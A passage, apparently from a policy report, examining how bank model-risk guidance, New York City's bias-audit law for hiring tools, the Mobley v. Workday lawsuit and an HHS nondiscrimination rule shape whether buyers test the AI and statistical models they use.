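Britain has since begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four as critical to the financial system: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. This supervision is meant to keep services running, and a bank is still responsible for its own checks on whatever it buys.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text is much shorter.

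| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought models | The agencies expect banks to validate their own use | Validation by the bank or outsiders is "an important element" of managing model risk |
| Checking results of bought models | On the bank's own outcomes | Sound practice, with no mention of whose outcomes |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Independent validators | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
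| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Overrides | Track and analyze them | Not mentioned |
| Size of bank | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text keeps most of the substance of the old one. Under the new text, a bank validating a vendor's model should still understand the design, usually test before launch, compare predictions with outcomes and keep monitoring. Orrick notes that much of the practical detail is gone, including the discussion of early warning measures and most of the material on benchmarking.

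The bigger change is that the agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. A bank that loses heavily on an untested credit model can therefore still expect supervisors to act. It is less clear what an examiner can do about an untested model that hasn't yet caused losses, which is when a test is most useful.

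SR 11-7 worked because banks expected criticism if they didn't follow it, and the agencies have now explicitly told them not to expect any. The promise may have made little formal difference, since the same footnote cites regulations on the role of guidance that each agency already had, and examiners' habit of treating SR 11-7 as binding was always hard to reconcile with its status as guidance.

The $30 billion threshold excludes a large majority of US banks, but the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. The definition of a model has also narrowed to "complex" methods, and it excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. For example, a vendor's fraud filter that blocks every foreign payment above a certain amount would not count as a model.

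The new text does not cover how to test a chatbot or a tool that drafts loan documents. The agencies explain that generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) are too new and changing too fast. They let each bank's own risk management decide what controls such tools need.

The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as reasons for the change. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, adds that practices which suit one bank may not suit another. Davis Polk quotes the OCC's press release, which says the change also aims to reduce unnecessary burden. That concern is fair, because if a small bank's only analyst has to document a model that hardly affects its lending, the analyst has less time to test the one that does.

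Critics have mostly focused on what the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the AI questions for themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address the risks of generative AI with or without guidance. A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Her concern was mainly cyberattacks, but the same policies also make it harder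 for examiners to act on untested models.

### What regulators have done since

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to have done so.

The OCC has partly filled the gap. On November 4 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The title follows a recent executive order that renamed artificial intelligence. The framework focuses on generative and agentic AI, and its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and vendor risk. It bases the intensity of controls on what could go wrong. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

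The OCC's framework imposes no requirements on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Almost every item in Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes what a bank "may" do. The law firm nevertheless recommends the framework as a guide to what examiners might consider. SR 11-7 also began as a document without legal force, and bankers who remember how examiners came to use it may prepare for questions about the new framework anyway.

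Examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts on AI risk, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State regulators may matter more for small banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI is safe.

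We don't know whether banks now test less. The only hint is Orrick's advice to clients, which suggests that banks review policies they built around the old guidance, including fixed validation cycles and rules on independence, and reconsider which tools belong in the inventory. A bank that follows this advice could use the time it saves to better test its most important models, or it could simply test less.

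### Why banks test

Three things could plausibly explain why banks test their models: they lose money when a credit model is wrong, they employ people who understand models, and examiners expect them to test.

*Direct loss* must explain some of the validation banks do, because *s*, the buyer's share of the harm, is high for a bad loan. (It isn't quite 1, because deposit insurance absorbs some of the losses when a bank fails.) Even in 2011, the agencies wrote that many of the practices they wanted were already common in the industry. But loss gives a bank little reason to look for errors that hurt only its customers. SR 11-7 describes a version of this problem inside banks, where staff are less likely to challenge a model whose mistakes work in their favor. It defines model risk mainly in terms of harm to the bank, and SR 26-2 narrows the definition further, to adverse *financial* consequences.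 So neither examination nor loss gives banks a strong reason to test for harm to applicants.

*Expertise* is harder to separate from the other factors. Banks have many people who can run a back-test, but they hired some of them because examiners expected validation. Expertise also doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since the British firms know their own systems well but have a poor understanding of the ones they buy.

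*Examination* best explains why validation became routine, including for models that banks bought. Banks surely spent some of their compliance budgets on the cheapest tests that would satisfy the examiner. But in the 2011 guidance, supervisors also told banks to give someone the job of testing and the power to stop a model, which raises *p*, the chance that a result changes a decision. The researchers who tested fraud detection in Nigeria attributed the lack of testing there to the absence of a regulatory requirement, and the American experience gives that explanation some support.

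The evidence that SR 11-7 increased validation at banks is weaker than it should be after 15 years. It rests on what law firms report about examiners and compliance spending, and nobody seems to have published a count of validations before and after 2011. Even a count would show only how much testing banks do. SR 11-7 contains a better measure of quality, which is how often a bank has changed or restricted a model because of what validation found. Banks and their examiners could work that out from the records, but the public can't because the records are confidential.

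The 2026 change offers a second chance to learn whether loan losses or examiners drive banks to test their models. It weakens the pressure from examiners, while loan losses cost banks as much as ever and banks still employ their validators for now. If losses drive testing, banks will continue to back-test credit models much as before. If examiners were the main reason, testing should fall first at banks under $30 billion, and for models whose mistakes harm customers, such as fraud filters that block genuine payments. Supervisors could check by comparing validation dates at banks just above and just below that threshold, before and after April 2026. The comparison would capture only the effect of the size threshold, since the promise not to criticize covers both groups, but it would still be better evidence than anything available now.

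## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City made testing a legal duty, but the agency that enforces it has mostly waited for complaints, which is nearly the opposite of the bank regulators' approach. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

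The law requires only a *bias audit*, which compares a hiring tool's results across groups defined by sex and race. This avoids the difficulty of measuring the tool's accuracy. A bias audit is a local evaluation if it uses the employer's own applicants, but it does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. Even a tool that scored people at random would do very well, because its results would differ little between groups.

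### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that scores, sorts or recommends people, if it relies on machine learning, statistics or AI and the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in a 2023 rule. The law now covers a tool only if the employer does at least one of these things:

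- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in deciding whom to advance, a phone interview 40% and references 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit as long as the score never overrules anyone. If the same tool's score counted for 45%, the interview for 35% and references for 20%, the employer would need an audit.

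Each employer decides for itself whether it is exempt. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that is exempt because it gives AI analysis of applicants' voices and body language the same weight as a couple of other factors. If the hiring manager in practice pays most attention to the AI, it is unclear how anyone outside the company would find out.

According to the questions and answers in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), software that searches a resume database for people to invite to apply is also exempt, because those people have not applied yet.

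An employer that uses a covered tool must get an audit every year from someone with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. It must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

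The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. In theory, fines could reach $547,500 a year, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues calculate in *Null Compliance* (2024). Each missing notice also counts as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify many applicants might owe more.

There is no fine for a bad result. The law does not require an employer to do anything about what an audit finds, though discrimination is still illegal under other laws. The vendor may arrange for an independent audit of its own tool, but only the employer is responsible for having one. (A lawsuit against the software company Workday is testing how far vendors are liable for discrimination.)

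### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.8. Auditors calculate ratios for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of sex and racial or ethnic category, such as Asian women. They may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

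Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

An impact ratio can also be low by chance. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of ten percentage points would occur about one time in six if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, a gap that size would almost never occur by chance. The city's rule does not require auditors to check for this. One of its examples includes a group of 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33. One more woman above the median would have raised the ratio to 0.44.

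For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Few employers set their cutoff exactly at the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the auditor reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 120 of them are men, the interview rate for women is 0.67 times the rate for men. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested a sepsis score at one threshold and used it at another, but here the city's rule sets the threshold for the test.

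Missing information about applicants is an even bigger problem. Many people don't state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer it. The auditor must report the number of such people but leaves them out of the ratios. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratios that the missing applicants could produce. Suppose that the employer in the example above had 20 more applicants whose sex it did not record, and that all of them could be women.

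| | Women who applied | Women who advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 20 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All 20 are women, and none advanced | 120 | 40 | 33% | 0.67 |
| All 20 are women, and all advanced | 120 | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |

The men's rate is 50% in every case. So an employer with a published ratio of 0.8 might have a tool that falls well short of the four-fifths rule or one that advances men and women at the same rate. The auditor could narrow the range, since the employer knows how many of the 20 advanced. If all 20 were women and nine advanced, the ratio would be about 0.82.

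Of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% were missing some race or sex data, and several had more applicants with missing data than with complete data. When the researchers calculated bounds on the impact ratios in audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is close to a worst case, because the applicants who leave the question blank are unlikely to all belong to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

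### Whose applicants the auditor counts

Normally an audit must use *historical data*, meaning results from real use of the tool, either from one employer or pooled from several. When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use *test data*, which is any other data. Three examples in the city's rule show how an employer's options depend on how long it has used the tool.

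| Employer | Its own data alone | Pooled data that include its own | Other employers' data alone | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Has none | Has none | Yes | Yes |
| Has used it for six months, with too little data | Not enough | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has used it for three years, with plenty of data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An employer in the first row can comply without testing the tool on any of its own applicants. It has no results from using the tool, but it could run a local test by having the software score last year's applicants, much as a hospital runs a model on old records. Those scores would seem to count as test data, so the law allows this. But the employer has little reason to do it. In another of the rule's examples, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from multiple employers.

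Employers in the other two rows must contribute their own data to use a pooled audit, but the rule doesn't set a minimum share or require the auditor to report each employer's results separately.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. In an invented example, 10,000 people, half of them men and half women, apply to employers that use the same tool. One employer has only 200 of the applicants and advances 50 of its 100 men and 25 of its 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.5. The others advance 2,450 of 4,900 men and 2,352 of 4,900 women, for a ratio of 0.96. In the pooled data, 50% of men and 47.5% of women advance, for a ratio of 0.95. The first employer can post that figure on its website and comply with the law, although it advances women at half the rate of men.

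Employers can differ this much because they set their own cutoffs and hire for different jobs. DCWP does not require employers in a pooled audit to be hiring for the same type of position, so a bank hiring analysts may share an audit with a chain hiring warehouse staff.

Pooling makes sense for an employer with a few dozen applicants a year, which is too few to calculate meaningful ratios for 14 combinations of race and sex. But employers with many applicants may also use a pooled audit.

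An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex has the even easier option of using test data. DCWP's guidance allows this when there isn't enough historical data for an audit. Its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. Such an employer could apparently keep using test data every year, however many people apply.

### What employers posted

Early counts of the audits differed considerably. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found five companies' results with help from lawyers and auditors. In a pilot for a larger study, Wright and colleagues found 14 employers' reports within a month of the start of enforcement.

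For the main study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer.

| | Employers searched | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
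| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether the roughly 95% without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer may have a good reason for not posting one, such as not using a hiring tool or having decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also have sent its notices by email, or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. But it may also never have heard of the law or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, a state in which the absence of an audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

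They also emailed the employers a survey to ask what they had missed. Only 26 of the 387 who received it completed it, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

Twenty-six answers are too few for a reliable percentage, and employers who were breaking the law had good reason not to reply. The survey also wasn't about how employers vet the tools they buy, so it isn't comparable to the American Hospital Association's questions to hospitals. It does suggest that much of the absence of published audits is explained by the law's scope, which employers judge for themselves.

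The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students could also have missed audits. They clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per employer, and most of the documents they thought were audits were actually other things, such as diversity statements or pay reports.

The results that employers did post were suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet when the same research group interviewed people who work for auditing companies, they said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the main study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. (It may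 simply have stopped using the tool in the city.)

Employers have a good reason not to publish a bad result, because a ratio below 0.8 could attract a federal investigation or help an applicant win a discrimination suit, and the law doesn't protect them from either. A one in 100 chance of the theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 costs an employer only about $5,500 a year on average, and a discrimination suit could easily cost more.

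This is the most direct evidence so far that buyers of AI, and not only sellers, fear having a bad result on record. It mainly shows that they are afraid to publish, though, since the clients who declined to post their audits had still paid for a test.

### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, because some covered several tools or jobs.

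Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. If scores are random, about half of every group will be above the median, so in a large enough sample every impact ratio will be close to 1 whether or not the real tool is biased. Another auditor's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

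The historical data counted in the 75% didn't necessarily come from the employer that posted the report, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it did. The clearest sign of shared data was that different employers had posted identical figures. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all used tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group had audited all four.

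Gerchick and colleagues couldn't establish why the figures matched. Pooled data are a plausible reason, and if that is why they matched, the reports may be legal. According to the city's explanation of the rule, employers that use the same tool may rely on the same audit if they supply any historical data they have. This contradicts Wright and colleagues, who believed that each employer had to publish a unique report.

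The two studies' figures for low ratios differ mostly because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues found that 2% of ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If each had a 2% chance of falling below 0.8, more than a third of audits would contain at least one low ratio. In the larger study, all of the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, where groups are smaller and chance affects the ratios more.

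The audits had other faults:

- In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's definition, since no group can do better than the most selected one. Most of these audits were DCI's work for HireVue customers, and the firm had used its own method of combining the data.
- In 86%, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.
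- In 62%, they couldn't find out which jobs the tool was for.

Some auditors and vendors drew conclusions that were much too strong. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although the audit had used only test data. An employer that relied on such labels would learn even less than one that read the ratios.

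### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and where companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology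 office for help.

Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published lists of companies with posted audits, and DCWP took the 32 names from those lists. So even this review could not have found a company that used a covered tool and posted no audit.

The city depends on complaints to find those companies, but few people complain, and their complaints can easily get lost. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP also asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who received no notice will rarely know that a tool was involved, let alone its name.

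Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP could investigate without one but rarely did.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The second point is fair. The first is weak, because null compliance means that the city would see little evidence even if violations were common. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to:

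- publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff to handle them and track each one;
- consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly;
- check whether employers renew their audits every year;
- use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

Demonstrations could help with the scope problem, since an official who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge how much the recruiter relies on its score. But DCWP would not commit to studying why it gets so few complaints, setting up a process to find violations that no one has complained about, or fully investigating the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. None of the changes would affect whose data an audit uses.

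The agency has since become tougher in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

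All this makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale doesn't show that the city has fined anyone over a hiring tool. The two proposed rules that the firm lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots.

### Did employers test more?

The law almost certainly increased the number of published audits. All 44 reports refer to it, and most would probably not exist without it. Some vendors may have audited their tools privately before the law, but applicants couldn't see the results.

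But the increase was small, and there is little sign that it continued. Of the 44 reports, 25 were from 2023 and 19 were from the first ten months of 2024. Thirteen of those 19 were follow-ups to reports from the year before, so only six were new. Some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the original. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

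Whether the law increased *local testing* is much less clear. Of the 13 pairs of reports, Gerchick and colleagues' list describes eight as audits of a tool, such as Eightfold's matching model, and only five as audits of one employer's use of a tool. Three of those five are from JetBlue, Citizens and Burlington, whose figures overlapped with one another's or with Pfizer's. That leaves Morgan Stanley and the law firm Sheppard Mullin as the most likely examples of employers that tested a tool on their own applicants two years in a row, though even this is a guess based on how the list describes the reports.

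The true number is probably higher, because employers may have tested tools without publishing the results. DLA Piper encourages similar private checking. It suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which helps keep the findings out of court. Such a review could be more thorough than a public audit, or it could cover only the paperwork.

The city could make many pooled audits more like local tests by requiring a separate set of ratios for each employer with enough applicants. This would cost little extra, because the auditor already has data from each employer that uses the tool. Employers would probably resist publishing those ratios for the same reason they hide bad audits now, but even a private copy would show an employer whether its results differ from the average.

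There is hardly any evidence that employers used the audit results. The law doesn't require them to, and the published audits don't show whether anyone moved a cutoff, asked the vendor for changes or dropped a tool in response. In the cost formula's terms, the law makes skipping the test slightly more expensive but does nothing to raise *p*, the chance that a result changes a decision. Bank supervisors, by contrast, told banks to give someone the power to reject a model.

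Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, even though they faced no real threat of enforcement. The company that told Wright and colleagues it did not use such tools for New York jobs made the same choice. Wright and colleagues see this as one of the law's more promising effects, because it makes employers think about whether they need the software. But these employers dropped the tools to avoid the law's requirements, not because a test had found bias. They may also have gone back to human recruiters, who can be biased and whose decisions the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

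## Liability and legal duties: the Workday lawsuit and the hospital discrimination rule

New York City can fine an employer for not having an audit. Liability law doesn't require a test, but a buyer whose model harms people may have to pay them. Liability therefore raises *s*, the share of the harm that the buyer bears, and lets the buyer decide how to test.

### When fear of a lawsuit leads to a test

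Suppose an employer thinks there is a one in four chance that its hiring tool discriminates against older applicants. If it does, there is a 4% chance that applicants will find out, sue and win $2 million. Leaving the tool alone then has an expected legal cost of 0.25 × 0.04 × $2 million = $20,000. A test that would certainly reveal the fault costs $10,000. If the employer finds a fault and does nothing, applicants can use the result in court, which raises their chance of winning from 4% to 10%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

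| Employer's situation | Expected legal cost without a test | With a test | Worth $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can fix or drop the tool | $20,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Can't fix or drop it | $20,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Can't fix or drop it, but the result stays out of court | $20,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Can fix it, but the vendor will pay 80% of any damages | $4,000 | $0 | No |
| Can fix it, but is already immune because it has a written AI policy | $0 | $0 | No |

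Liability leads an employer to test a model only if the employer would bear the loss and could act on the results. Keeping the results out of court removes a reason not to test, but an employer that can't act on them still gains nothing from testing.

The savings from testing depend heavily on the 4% chance. Most rejected applicants never learn that a tool scored them, so few can sue. If the chance were 40%, the employer in the first row would save $200,000 by testing, and even the employer whose vendor pays most of the damages would save $40,000.

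A patient harmed by a missed case of sepsis usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the hospital or doctor failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge this partly by what others in the field do. When few hospitals test their models, one that skips testing is following normal practice, but skipping it becomes harder to defend as testing spreads. In the national survey, 71% of hospitals reported testing most of their models, which might one day help a patient who sues one of the others.

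### What Derek Mobley claims

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use it and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person made the decision. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

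Workday replied that discrimination law applies to employers and that it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to go ahead. The law's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, so a vendor can be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

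Part of her reasoning was that exempting vendors could leave applicants with nobody to sue for intentional discrimination. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers that buy it don't know it does this. The lawyer acknowledged that applicants could bring an intentional discrimination claim only against an employer that knew.

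Her example also shows why an employer might prefer not to test. If a test revealed the pattern, the employer would then know about it.

Lin dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination, so his case rests on *disparate impact*. Under this theory, a hiring practice can be illegal if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. Employers and vendors can't defend themselves by saying they didn't know about the disadvantage, so disparate impact gives them a much better legal reason to test than liability for intentional discrimination does.

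Lin has not found that Workday's software discriminates. When a judge decides whether to dismiss a case, she has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

### The case in late 2026

In May 2025 the same court let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim as a *collective action*, a group lawsuit that people must opt into (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). The order covered people who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its software had not recommended. The group could be very large. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had said that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected in that period.

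Lin reasoned that all these applicants were challenging the same recommendation system. One part of it, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She did not decide which ratings would count as not recommending someone. The plaintiffs needed little evidence at this stage, and the order only let them notify other applicants.

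Workday lost several more rulings in 2026. In March Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let the company appeal that point before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. Between those two rulings, she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

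More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday asked Lin on November 10 to break up that group and to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the company's filings.

### Has anyone tested the software for age bias?

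After more than three and a half years, the lawsuit does not seem to have produced a public measurement of whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit.

Workday says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Its best statistical argument is that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. If this is true, it is a problem for the plaintiffs, but it is weak evidence that the software is fair. People joined the lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, so we would expect them to report rejections from both groups.

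A single employer could run a better test by comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced before and after it switched the feature on. It might not need their exact ages, because many employers already have graduation dates from applicants' resumes. Lin's 2025 order cites a case against Google in which the judge told the two sides to work out how to use graduation dates as a substitute for age. New York City's audits would not show whether the feature treats older applicants differently, because they cover only sex and race.

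Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But in its defense, it has also told the court that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that recruiters at each employer make the decisions. If so, even a careful test by Workday can't show what happens at a particular employer, which is a good reason for employers to run their own tests.

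### What vendor liability does to the employer

Formally, the rulings don't reduce employers' responsibility. Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law has also barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

Vendor liability could still make employers less careful. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and applicants can sue one vendor far more easily than they can work out which of those organizations used an AI feature on them and sue each one. If applicants sue the vendor, an employer can expect to pay for less of the harm, even though its legal duties are the same.

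The vendor, on the other hand, gets a stronger reason to test. That helps find faults in the product itself, where one good test by Workday could help thousands of customers, but it helps much less with faults that depend on an employer's own cutoff, settings or mix of jobs. It is probably best to hold both liable, so that the vendor looks for faults in the product and the employer looks for faults in how it uses the product. A vendor worried about its customers' mistakes could also require them to test in its contracts. It is unclear whether Workday's customers have tested more since Mobley sued.

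Employers also face less risk of federal enforcement than they did when the case began. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order doesn't stop private lawsuits like Mobley's.

### The hospital discrimination rule

US hospitals have a legal duty that applies directly to the tools they use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), a hospital:

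- must not discriminate through its use of such tools (in effect since July 5, 2024);
- must make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose inputs include any of the traits listed in the law (since May 1, 2025);
- must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies (also since May 1, 2025).

The rule covers nearly all US hospitals, because HHS now treats Medicare payments as federal assistance (DLA Piper (2024)). It also binds clinics, nursing homes and insurers that take federal money. Anything that supports clinical decisions can count as a tool, including a paper flowchart or a sepsis model. Hospitals can't pass the duty to vendors. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery advises in *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that a hospital's liability is separate from the developer's.

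The rule does not require hospitals to test models on their own data. A hospital can identify the covered tools by asking vendors what inputs their models use. This duty depends on a model's inputs, regardless of how well it performs, so a model that uses patients' sex is covered even if it is equally accurate for everyone. But if a model underestimated the needs of people who have trouble getting care and used none of the listed traits as inputs, the hospital would have no specific duty to identify or fix it, and only the general ban would apply.

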